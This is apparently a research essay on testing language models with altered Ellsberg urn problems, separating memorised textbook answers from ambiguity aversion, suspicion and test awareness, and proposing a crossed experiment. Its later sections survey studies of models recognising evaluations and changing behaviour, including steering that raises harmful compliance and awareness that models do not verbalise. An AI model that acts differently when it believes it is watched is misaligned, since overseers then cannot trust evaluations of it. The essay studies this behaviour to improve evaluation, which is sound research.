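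We would expect this result if the models were retrieving answers, since a memorised answer no longer helps when the right answer changes. But the result is a correlation, and although the analysis allowed for some riddles being easier than others, a riddle that a model has memorised may also strongly suggest a trick.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the same number of riddles nearly word for word, but Gemini got 86.0% of the altered copies right, compared with 34.6% for Claude. A model can have memorized a riddle and still answer correctly when the question has changed. Similarly, a model that could recite Ellsberg's problem would not necessarily be choosing from memory.

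### Whether thinking helps

None of the nine models used a thinking mode, and each gave only an answer and a one-sentence explanation, so they had little chance to notice that the cowboy's horse no longer mattered. With thinking on, they might have done much better on the copies.

Earlier results suggest that thinking doesn't always solve the problem. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". In one puzzle, whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Starting with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, they can never all become the same colour. The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each can meet a yellow one and they all end up maroon.

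The models, some of which used thinking, did well on the puzzles and poorly on the unpuzzles. Malek and colleagues then gave 64 of the unpuzzles new stories, for example replacing chameleons with football fans. Every model did better on these versions, even though the logic was the same. This is good evidence that the familiar look caused some of the errors, because a model that couldn't do the reasoning should have struggled with both versions.

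Thinking can even give a model more opportunity to go wrong. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested reasoning models on trivial counting questions that resembled famous paradoxes. The models typically first named the paradox, such as the Birthday Paradox, then tried to apply its solution. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate the longer they reasoned. Both models, like those that Malek and colleagues tested, are now old.

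A more recent experiment is closer to the urns because it involves a choice with known odds. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) altered the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it. The famous answer is to switch to the remaining door, which wins the car two-thirds of the time.

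In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens one of the others at random from those hiding a sheep, and it turns out to be the ordinary one. There are three cases, each with a starting probability of 1/3:

- If the contestant picked the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. This case contributes 1/3.
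- If the contestant picked the car, the host had an even chance of revealing the ordinary sheep. This case contributes 1/6.
- If the contestant picked the ordinary sheep, the host could not have revealed it. This case contributes nothing.

Staying therefore wins with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, but several models recommended switching. Avena and colleagues tested eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning and found that reasoning generally helped on their counterintuitive problems, but they don't report how many models made this mistake.

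The mistake is also hard to interpret, because a model that guessed wrongly among the three possible answers (switch, stay, or it makes no difference) would give the famous one about half the time. Questions with many possible answers avoid this difficulty. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrote mathematics problems to ask for a different quantity and found that models sometimes gave the original answer anyway. In one case, a model correctly calculated −1, rejected this because a number of feet can't be negative, and adjusted its calculation to reach 20, the answer to the original problem. Such errors were more common with older sets of problems, which are more likely to be in the models' training data.

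Remembered answers sometimes cause few errors. *MemoReason* (2026) changed the numbers and dates in documents about familiar subjects but kept the names, then measured how often models' wrong answers matched the original facts. On reasoning questions, the average rate was 1.95% to 3.22% across four models. This average counts a question as zero if the model never got it wrong, which lowers the rate, but familiar names still did not usually lead models back to the original answers.

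When a model chooses between two urns, the famous answer may be the only wrong one, so a careless mistake could easily look like an answer from memory. An altered urn problem therefore needs a comparison like the one with the football fans, which keeps the altered odds but makes the problem look unfamiliar.

### A famous game cut short

In the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss and doubles with each additional toss needed. Heads first comes on toss *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ and pays $2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite, yet people famously offer only a small amount to play.

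In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At a temperature of 0.7, all but two made finite bids, and the median across all 28 was $10, which looks like human caution.

Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduced its expected value to $21. Each toss contributes $1, and the remaining dollar presumably comes from a prize for 20 tails in a row. At the same temperature, 26 of the 28 models bid in line with that value. The median bid more than doubled, although the shorter game can never pay more than the original.

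A stable dislike of risk can't explain this difference. The models may have reproduced what people usually pay for the famous game, then calculated the value of the unfamiliar version. But the original game's expected value is infinite, which isn't a practical bid, so a model has to choose a number some other way. The answers may have changed simply because the shorter game has a finite expected value that the models could calculate.

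Models varied in how they responded to other changes to the game. When they had $10,000 and could play 100 times, about half bid $100 a game, the most they could afford if they played every game. When their wealth rose from $100 to $10,000, only five of the 28 raised their bids moderately, as people would be expected to. Thirteen offered nearly everything they had, and the other ten responded weakly or not at all. Asking the models to imagine they were human left most of these patterns unchanged. Most models had reasoning turned off in these tests too.

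The models tended to answer the altered riddles as if they were the familiar versions, but in the shortened game they tended to follow the actual numbers. This is possibly because the game included a new limit and asked for a number, which invited a calculation, while the riddles changed only a few words in a question that seemed to need a clever answer. Altered urn problems could resemble either. A change from 50 winning balls to 49 is easy to overlook, but it is harder to miss a statement that the unknown urn has at least 60 winning balls.

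### Two draws that must match

A player who follows the maxmin rule may still choose the known urn after one of its winning balls is removed. If a model did the same, we couldn't tell whether it was ambiguity averse or repeating an answer from its training data.

The two-ball bet, which pays if two draws from the same urn match in colour (with the first ball put back), gets around this. With a share *p* of red balls, the chances of two reds and two blacks add up to

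*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 1/2 + 2(*p* − 1/2)².

The last term contains a square, so it can't be negative, and the chance of winning is never below one half. With 60 red balls and 40 black, the chance is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The known urn, with 50 of each, gives 0.5.

The unknown urn is at least as good as the known urn whatever it contains, so neither a single prior nor the maxmin rule can justify strictly preferring the known urn. The unknown urn may be much better. A player who thinks every number of red balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely has a 67% chance of winning from it.

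Many people choose the known urn anyway. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, Jabarian and Lazarus (2023) asked 708 Americans what sure amount they valued as much as each of several bets with a $3 prize. Of these participants, 44.6% valued two draws from the known urn above two draws from the unknown one, and 54.9% valued an ordinary single-draw bet on the known urn above the two-draw bet on the unknown urn. Jabarian and Lazarus (2022) emphasized the 55% figure in an earlier version of the paper, but the 45% figure is the better comparison because both bets involve two draws.

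These percentages count anyone who valued the known urn more, however small the difference, so they probably include some careless answers. The averages are more convincing. People valued the two-ball bet at about $1.10 with the known urn and $1.01 with the unknown one, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Jabarian and Lazarus tested whether people avoid the unknown urn because they don't realise that an uneven urn helps them. They asked 179 of the participants about urns with different ranges of red balls, and 147 gave values consistent with more uneven urns being better. Answering these questions first did not make people less inclined to avoid the unknown urn. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people dislike ambiguity itself, not just the possibility of worse odds. They could not rule out that some people thought the urn's contents changed between draws, but that mistake alone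 would make the two urns seem equally good and give no reason to prefer the known one.

For a model, the bet needs a small change to prevent ties. A model that follows the maxmin rule and allows for an even mixture would be indifferent between the urns, because the worst case for each is a 50% chance of winning. Saying that at least 60 of the 100 balls in the unknown urn are the same colour, without saying which colour, would break the tie in favour of the unknown urn. That urn would then win at least 52% of the time, though its exact odds would still be unknown. Replacing a red ball in the known urn with a black one wouldn't help, since a 49:51 mixture raises that urn's chance of a match to 50.02%.

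### A coin toss between the unknown colours

Offering the player a coin toss also makes the famous answer wrong under the maxmin rule. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) let students bet on white, green or yellow for a $10 prize, with 49 white balls in the known urn and an unknown mix of green and yellow in the other. Some students could also choose to have a fair coin decide between green and yellow after the draw.

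This is Raiffa's coin toss, which wins half the time whatever the unknown urn contains, so it beats the 49% chance of winning with white. Players could always toss a coin privately, but they might not think of it or might not stick to the result. Making the toss one of the options removes both obstacles.

Some students also watched short videos before choosing. The first explained why the coin wins half the time. The second pointed out that after the coin lands, the player is left with a bet with unknown odds.

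| Videos | White, when there was no coin option | White, when there was a coin option | Coin, when there was a coin option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| First only | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

When given no explanation, over a third of students chose white even though the coin was plainly better. The share fell to 23% after both videos, though chance could just barely explain this drop. Among students without the coin option, for whom white is consistent with ambiguity aversion, 58% chose it after the same arguments. The difference between 58% and 23% is highly significant, but Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test it only after seeing the data.

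The researchers take the results to mean that some people choose white by mistake, while others dislike unknown odds even after thinking it through. The same could be true of models. Explaining the coin option in the prompt would show whether a model stops choosing white once it has the argument, though the explanation may also suggest which answer the researcher wants.

The companion experiment, *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, builds the same safeguard into the problem without mentioning a coin. Players see two draws from the green-and-yellow urn, and a third draw decides the bet. They must plan in advance what to bet on after each possible result of the first two draws. Green then yellow is as likely as yellow then green, whatever the mixture, so a player who bets on green after one and yellow after the other wins half of those cases. That is better than betting on white after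 both. Of 27 people, 18 chose a plan that was worse than another plan whatever the urn contained. This version is harder to follow than the one with a coin, but it gives a model less of a hint.

### What the altered urns would show about a model

No published study appears to have given language models the two-ball bet or the coin option. Tak and colleagues never made the known urn clearly the worse choice, and Wang and colleagues compared stated chances with vague words and did not use urns.

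The table shows what different kinds of model should choose. In the first row, the model using the maxmin rule puts the chance of winning from the unknown urn at between 0.3 and 0.7. The suspicious model assumes that somebody filled the unknown urn unfairly, but that the draws and the coin toss are honest.

| Altered problem | Repeats the typical human answer | Uses the maxmin rule | Has an even single prior | Suspects a rigged urn |
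|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 winning balls in the known urn, one colour on offer | Known | Known | Unknown | Known |
| 49 white balls in the known urn, with bets on green, yellow or a coin toss between them | Known | Coin | Coin or either colour | Coin or one of the colours |
| Two draws must match, and at least 60 balls in the unknown urn are one unnamed colour | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

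The first problem doesn't separate memory from ambiguity aversion or suspicion, but the other two do. In those, choosing the known urn would fit neither the maxmin rule nor a suspicion that someone had rigged the unknown urn.

Textbook recognition would then be a strong candidate explanation, but not the only one. People who have never heard of Ellsberg also choose the known urn in these bets, so a model might share the dislike of ambiguity itself that Jabarian and Lazarus describe. Or it might fail to work out the odds. Researchers could ask the model separately for the chance that two draws match when an urn holds 60 red balls and 40 black. If it answers 52% but still chooses the known urn, poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation.

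Researchers could separate memory from a dislike of ambiguity by moving the altered bet into an unfamiliar story, as Malek and colleagues did with their unpuzzles. If a model chose the known urn in the urn version but the unknown odds in the new story, it would probably be relying on its memory of urn problems. If it chose the known odds in both, it would more likely have a general aversion to unknown odds, even when they can only help.

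If a model instead chose the unknown urn or the coin, that would show that it doesn't repeat the famous answer to every problem that looks like Ellsberg's. But it could still repeat the answer to the standard version, just as the models in the St. Petersburg study may have remembered an answer to the original game and calculated the value of the shorter one. An even single prior, a rule of breaking ties towards known odds, and the maxmin rule could all still explain its choice in the standard problem.

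The altered problems may be in the training data too. The two-ball paper has been public since at least 2022 and the coin-toss paper since 2024, so a recent model could have learned from them that the known urn is the inferior choice, or that many people choose it anyway, and either memory could determine its answer. These papers are much less famous than Ellsberg's, and models seem to remember ordinary research poorly. Researchers could check directly whether a model remembers them by using the completion test, giving it the first 40% of each published description and seeing how closely it reproduces the rest.

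A better safeguard is to change the altered problem again, so that the player wins if the two draws are *different* colours. The chance of winning is then 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never above one half and is 0.48 for a mixture of 60 and 40. This one-word change to the bet makes the known urn the better choice. If the unknown urn has at least 60 balls of one colour, a model that follows the odds should choose it when the draws must match and choose the known urn when they must differ. A model that has memorised an answer to the two-ball bet would probably choose the same urn both times.

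## Whether recognising a test changes what models do

Test awareness could explain a model's preference for the known urn only if the model recognises the urn problem as a test and answers differently because of it. There is good evidence that models can recognise tests, but the evidence that this changes their behaviour is mixed, and nearly all of it comes from safety tests rather than choices between gambles.

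### How well models spot a test

Researchers measure recognition by showing a model transcripts of conversations, some from tests and some from real use. They usually ask the model several questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation came from a test. The transcript's score is the share of answers in which the model calls it a test.

The usual summary of these scores is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three test transcripts score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The test transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

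That is also the best overall result in the first systematic measurement, by Needham, Edkins and colleagues in 2025. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and the best AUROC on transcripts of models working as agents was 0.95. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 746 newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Its 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family, so models released since then can probably spot tests at least as well.

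The choice of questions affects these scores. Needham and colleagues selected five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues searched a pool of 20 for the best combination for each model, and found that a fixed set could lower the AUROC by up to 0.08. A single model's answers can also depend on the question. When asked about the motive behind conversations from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never called them tests, but it nearly always did when asked where they came from. These answers can be consistent, since a task can have a practical purpose and still come from a test set.

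The source of the real-use transcripts also affects the scores. In another experiment, six models each supplied real-use transcripts and judged all six sets. All six rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, scoring them about 0.16 lower on average than the others. The model that produced a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would account for none. Li and colleagues recommend using real-use transcripts from the same family as the model being tested, and offer a statistical correction for when there aren't enough. The range from 0.76 to 0.89 was calculated without that correction, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

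Another limitation of AUROC is that it only measures whether tests rank above real conversations. A model that gave every real conversation a score of 0.8 and every test 0.9 would have a perfect AUROC, even though it rated every conversation as probably a test. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to bet on coloured balls for a practical reason, so there are few real urn problems to tell apart from tests. We therefore need to know how often a model treats an urn problem as a test, which AUROC doesn't measure.

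### Recognising the format instead of the purpose

A model can also get a good AUROC for telling tests from real use without working out the purpose of a question. Benchmarks often use multiple-choice questions and strict answer formats, while real users write more loosely, so the model can rely on these differences instead.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, examined whether 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters could tell tests from real requests. On 500 chat transcripts, 24 of the models did better than chance. The best AUROC was 0.714, below the human score of 0.819 that they quote from Needham and colleagues. They then used 5,733 prompts in which the format no longer showed which were tests, because some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual messages. The best AUROC fell to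 0.622. Gemma 2 9B, one of the stronger models, dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, about the same as guessing, because it had been calling anything in a benchmark format a test.

These models are small, and leading models may rely less on format. But if format is a strong cue, changing the story of the urn problem won't do much to hide the test. The depot problem has no urns or coloured balls, yet it ends with numbered questions and a short list of permitted answers.

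### Telling a model that someone will grade it

The simplest way to find out whether recognition affects behaviour is to tell the model about the test. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. This fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real.

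Both statements had nearly the same effect, which is odd because one suggests a test and the other suggests real use. If the belief that they were being tested drove the models' behaviour, we might expect the statements to have opposite effects. Perhaps both signalled that the answers mattered.

The effects also varied widely between models. Calling the situation hypothetical barely changed average compliance, but raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30.1 percentage points. Of the 140 combinations of model and wording, 21 showed a statistically significant change when a language model marked the answers, but only one did when Nayan and colleagues searched for keywords instead. Urn experiments avoid this dependence on the marking method because the model's answer is one urn or the other.

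### Turning test awareness up and down

Telling a model about a test also gives it new information, which might change its behaviour for reasons other than recognising the test. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed the model rather than the prompt, using three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each.

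The researchers first collected passages of reasoning in which a model considered whether the user was testing it, and passages in which it only worked on the task. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two from the model's internal activations. This gave them a direction associated with test awareness, which they strengthened or weakened by editing the model's weights. In QwQ-32B, strengthening the direction raised the share of responses that showed test awareness from 17.7% to 57.9%, while weakening it lowered the share to 0.8%.

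They then gave the models 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as using a document tool to forge an academic transcript. One task in each pair named a real institution, such as Stanford University, and the other named an obviously invented one, such as Test University. The table shows how often each model carried out the tasks.

| Model | Institution | Test awareness lowered | Model unchanged | Test awareness raised |
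|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

Two of the models complied more with harmful requests when they were more aware of being tested, which makes sense if a model assumes that its actions in a test have no real consequences. In Qwen3-32B, however, lowering test awareness roughly doubled compliance, and raising it also increased compliance slightly. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that the unedited model had been refusing partly because it suspected a test. But since edits in both directions increased compliance, they may also have weakened refusals in some way unrelated to tests.

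A good check is to make an equally large change in a random direction. Nayan and colleagues ran this check on Llama 3.1 8B, adding directions to its activations rather than editing its weights. Pushing the model towards test awareness made harmful requests succeed more often, and pushing it towards real use made them succeed less often, by up to 7.5 points either way. Random changes had no such effect.

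Test awareness can make one model behave worse but another behave better. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites an Anthropic finding that suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made the model more likely to misbehave when researchers tempted it to.

The effect also depends on the task. Abdelnabi and Salem found that editing the same three models did not significantly change compliance on two other sets of harmful requests, which asked for written answers instead of an action. They suspect that partial compliance in long answers was too hard to mark reliably.

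### Editing what the model writes

Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning, adding or deleting a sentence such as "this is probably a test", and then let the model continue. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, summarise two such studies with different results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that these edits changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), in *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour*, added and removed statements of test awareness in open reasoning models and found at most small effects on the answers.

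The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they measured different behaviour. Knecht and colleagues' result is also narrower than their title suggests. When a sentence about a test is deleted, the model may still recognise the test from the unchanged prompt, and when one is added, the model may not rely on it. The result is good evidence that *stating* test awareness has little effect, but weaker evidence that *recognising* a test has little effect.

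Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found something similar without editing any reasoning. Kaplan put 100 examples of medical advice into the prompt, then asked Qwen3.5-9B about unrelated matters, such as whether it would take more resources than a task needed. The model's reasoning mentioned being tested on 39% of questions when the advice was correct and 75% when it was harmful. But the share of answers showing good behaviour on the resource questions differed by less than one percentage point.

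The model mentioned tests much more often, but its behaviour hardly changed. However, Kaplan chose which words counted as mentions after seeing the data, and the model already answered these questions correctly more than 90% of the time, so it had little room to improve.

Other studies have found that models that mention a test tend to behave more safely. This correlation is hard to interpret because the most blatantly harmful requests are probably also the most obvious tests. A model might refuse such a request because it is harmful, while also remarking that it looks like a test.

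### Recognising, acting and controlling

Nayan and colleagues checked whether test awareness is a single trait. If it were, the models best at spotting tests should also change their behaviour most. They compared six measures across their models, including how well a model classified transcripts, how clearly its internal activations separated tests from real use, how much the wording of a harmful request affected its compliance, and how easily rewording a prompt disrupted its ability to spot tests.

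Only one of the 15 possible correlations was significant. Models that were better at recognising test transcripts were less affected by the wording of harmful requests, with a correlation of −0.79. Allowing for model size hardly changed this. Nayan and colleagues conclude that recognising a test, acting on that recognition, and being easy for researchers to control are largely separate.

Claude Opus 4.6's AUROC of 0.89 therefore doesn't show that its behaviour in tests is unusual. It might recognise nearly every test and behave as it would otherwise, while a less capable model might rarely recognise a test but change its answer whenever a prompt includes the word "grader". An urn experiment would have to measure both recognition and its effect for each model.

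### Why silence doesn't show that a model is unaware

A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so researchers can't rely on reading its reasoning and discarding the runs that mention a test.

Donnelly and colleagues describe an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Judged by spontaneous mentions alone, the newer model would have seemed less aware of being tested. Asking afterwards is also imperfect, because the question might prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have during the interaction.

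Mentions also undercount awareness because a remark about a test could be in reasoning that researchers never see. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* points out that most companies give outsiders only limited access to their models' reasoning.

Internal activations might reveal test awareness that a model's responses don't show. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured how activations differed between prompts saying that a model was talking to a real user and prompts saying that it was talking to an evaluator. In all six open models tested, this difference helped separate real conversations from benchmark questions, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark contained no sign of test awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which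 responses would mention a test.

This looks like awareness that the models don't express, but format could again be the explanation. The real conversations and the benchmark questions differed in style as well as purpose, so the signal may reflect the difference in style.

To check whether such a signal detects unspoken awareness, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to mark its answers when it recognises one. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning.

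When the system prompt identified it as one of these models, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, even though its reasoning mentioned only 17% of the time that it was answering a test question. When the prompt also said that the interaction was not an evaluation, the sign almost disappeared.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They compared three kinds of method on four sets of prompts. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72, and none did better than chance on every set. If these methods are unreliable on a model trained to reveal its awareness, they can't yet show that an ordinary model is unaware.

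The sign is itself limited, because it tended to appear on prompts that the original model had recognised as exam questions, but not on those where that model had suspected the user was probing its limits. It appeared in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench's harmful requests. An urn problem resembles an exam question more than a harmful request, so exam recognition is probably the relevant kind of awareness. But the sign appeared in only 18.9% of answers to multiple-choice questions about safety, so a list of options isn't enough on its own to produce it.

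### From harmful requests to urns

Nearly all of these experiments measured behaviour with an obviously approved answer, such as refusing to forge a transcript. The approved answer to an urn problem is not obvious, so a model trying to satisfy a grader could choose either urn, depending on which answer it predicts the grader prefers.

The urn problem could also be *more* sensitive to test awareness. A model with an even prior has no reason to prefer either urn, so even a slight tendency to please graders could decide its choice. The same tendency may not affect whether a model refuses harmful requests, because a model that has learned to refuse them has a strong reason to keep doing so. The small effects that Knecht and colleagues found don't rule out a larger effect on the urn problem.

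In the closest experiment with gambles, Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble. They tried adding 31 pieces of information to the prompt, none of which should affect a real preference. One was that a financial adviser would review the answer, which is a mild version of telling a model that someone will grade it.

To measure how much these additions mattered, Mikaelson and colleagues set aside the most variable fifth of the results and compared the rest. The sure amount at which the model was indifferent didn't change for GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6, changed by 0.001 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and varied by about 0.9 tokens for Claude Opus 5.

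GPT-5.6 Sol's way of breaking ties also seems fairly robust. The gamble is worth the same as a sure 10 tokens. If one of the remaining additions had made the model switch between them, its indifference point would have moved by about one token, but it didn't.

Besides the gamble's known odds, there are two other reasons for caution. The result for the adviser sentence could have been among those that Mikaelson and colleagues set aside. The basic prompt also told the model that it was playing a choice game, so the experiment may have compared only prompts that all looked like obvious tests.

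Bose's experiments with gpt-oss-120B show that naming a famous experiment, which is a stronger cue, can have a large effect. But the name also indicates which result to expect, so the effect could come from textbook recognition rather than test awareness. Telling the model only that researchers will study its answer would separate the two better.

### Real and hypothetical stakes

Real use also differs from a test in having real stakes, which sometimes affect people's choices. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes an experiment by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in which people were more risk averse when they would actually receive the winnings. But *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) found no difference between real and hypothetical payments when people chose between being paid earlier or later. So even for people, we can't assume that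 real stakes matter equally for every kind of choice.

Experiments on language models rarely involve real stakes. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published papers and found that only six described any payment to the model, and two of those did so only for some tasks. The study's own standard prompt described a hypothetical payment. With that prompt, GPT-4o's choices about risk were almost perfectly consistent, averaging 1.000 on a scale from 0 to 1.

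A high score is weak evidence of how ambiguity-averse a model is, because cautious and bold models can both be perfectly consistent. A real stake could therefore make a model more cautious without changing its score.

It isn't clear what a real stake would be for a model. A chatbot can't spend $100, and promising it money might make the prompt look even more artificial, as Qwen3-8B's reasoning about $20 and $30 suggests. A more natural approach is to have the choice affect someone else, for example by having the model choose a depot while filling an actual order. Recognition could then differ between the real order and an identical hypothetical one, but the harm from a wrong choice would differ too.

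### How large the effect would have to be

No direct test exists, but we can calculate how much test awareness would have to change a model's choices to explain the urn results. Suppose a model would choose each urn half the time if it didn't suspect a test. For it to choose the known urn 99% of the time, test awareness would have to raise the odds of that choice from 1:1 to 99:1.

The largest change in odds from Abdelnabi and Salem's edits was much smaller. Lowering Qwen3-32B's test awareness raised its compliance with tasks involving invented institutions from 37.5% to 68.0%. The odds rose from 0.6 to about 2.1, a factor of 3.5. The same change in odds would turn an even split between the urns into about 78% (3.5/4.5) for one urn. That would be easy to detect, but well short of the nearly unanimous choices in the urn experiments.

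This calculation assumes that test awareness has a moderate effect of similar size in both kinds of problem, which may be wrong. If a model infers that the grader wants the known urn and answers accordingly, it could choose that urn every time. Naming the Asch experiment, for example, changed gpt-oss-120B's answers far more than any of Abdelnabi and Salem's edits changed compliance. Test awareness could therefore explain a nearly unanimous preference for the known urn, but only if the model confidently and consistently infers which answer the grader wants.

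## An experiment that tests the explanations together

Rewording the urn problem can reveal textbook recognition, and telling a model about a grader can reveal test awareness. But an experiment that changes only one of these can't show how much each explanation contributes. A crossed design changes several things and tries every combination. Three factors with two versions each give eight combinations, or cells:

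- the story is either Ellsberg's urns or a new one, such as the two depots;
- the odds are either the original ones or altered so that the unknown option is better;
- the test cues are either present, in a note about grading, or reduced, in a note about ordinary use.

Nobody appears to have run this design on a language model.

### Writing the prompt

With the original odds, the urn version could read:

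> Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, all red or black. A machine filled Urn B from a supply of unknown mix and sealed it before anyone planned these bets. A computer fault then erased most of the colour count, and nobody has looked inside the urn. The surviving part shows at least 30 balls of each colour. Question 1: You win if you draw a red ball. The prize is $100 from Urn A and $102 from Urn B. Which urn do you choose? Question 2: Suppose instead that you win if you draw a black ball. The urns and prizes are the same. Which urn do you choose?

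The extra $2 prevents ties. A model with an even prior values either bet on Urn B at $51, compared with $50 for Urn A. A model that follows the maxmin rule values Urn B at only $30.60 (a 30% chance of $102), so it chooses Urn A both times. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, did the same with people, offering €10.20 for a win from the unknown bag and €10 for a win from the known one.

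The altered version changes only Urn A, which now holds 25 red balls, 25 black balls and 50 white balls that never win. A bet on either colour has a 25% chance of winning with Urn A and at least a 30% chance with Urn B, so Urn B is better for both colours whatever its mixture. In the depot story, North would stock 25 valves of each type and 50 that fit no order.

People respond to changes like this. When Oechssler and Roomets raised the marbles of the known colour from 9 to 11 out of 30, the share of students betting on that colour rose from 45.5% to 76.2%.

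The machine and the lost record are meant to reduce suspicion. Oechssler and Roomets went further and had the students hammer the nails into their machine, so that even the experimenters couldn't predict its output. Still, 45.5% bet on the known colour, which was not significantly different from the 37.7% who did so with an ordinary urn. An extra version for models, in which someone who profits from the model's losses fills Urn B, would show whether the model's choices depend on who filled the urn.

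The prompt should not promise to pay for one of the two questions at random. Like Raiffa's coin toss, picking the question at random would remove the ambiguity for a player who chose Urn B both times. Baillon and colleagues tested this on more than 400 people. About 50% chose the known bag when they made a single choice, but only 25% to 29% made the ambiguity-averse choices when they answered several questions and a die roll determined which one counted.

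The two notes used as cues should be about the same length and in the same place. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) added different notes to the same base sentence in this way. A note about a scored safety evaluation had about three and a half times as much effect on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. A note about logging responses to improve the service had much less effect on both, so a similar note would suit the reduced-cue version. The urn problem is harmless, so we should expect a fairly small cue effect unless the model has a clear idea of what the grader wants.

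The answer format should be the same in every cell. Wang and colleagues found that switching from open answers to multiple choice significantly changed the choices of all four models in about half of the games tested. If only the graded version used multiple choice, the effect of the format could be mistaken for an effect of the cue.

### What each explanation predicts

The table describes four models, each fitting one explanation perfectly. The ambiguity-averse model applies the maxmin rule to chances between 30% and 70%. The model that recognises the textbook problem repeats the typical human answer when the problem involves urns, and otherwise has an even prior. The suspicious model takes each offer as a sign that the winning outcome is scarce, and gives that outcome a 40% chance. The test-aware model has an even prior, but when it expects a grader, it chooses the option with the best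 worst case to look prudent.

"Known" means choosing the known option for both outcomes, and "unknown" means choosing the unknown option for both. The last column lists additional measures that could distinguish between explanations when their predictions agree.

| Story, odds and cues | Ambiguity aversion | Textbook recognition | Suspicion | Test awareness | Measures that separate matching answers |
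|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urns, original, graded | Known | Known | Known | Known | Free choice of outcome, stated probabilities, completion test, familiarity question |
| Urns, original, ordinary use | Known | Known | Known | Unknown | Free choice of outcome, stated probabilities, completion test, familiarity question |
| Urns, altered, graded | Unknown | Known | Unknown | Unknown | None: the three that agree all follow the odds |
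| Urns, altered, ordinary use | Unknown | Known | Unknown | Unknown | None: the three that agree all follow the odds |
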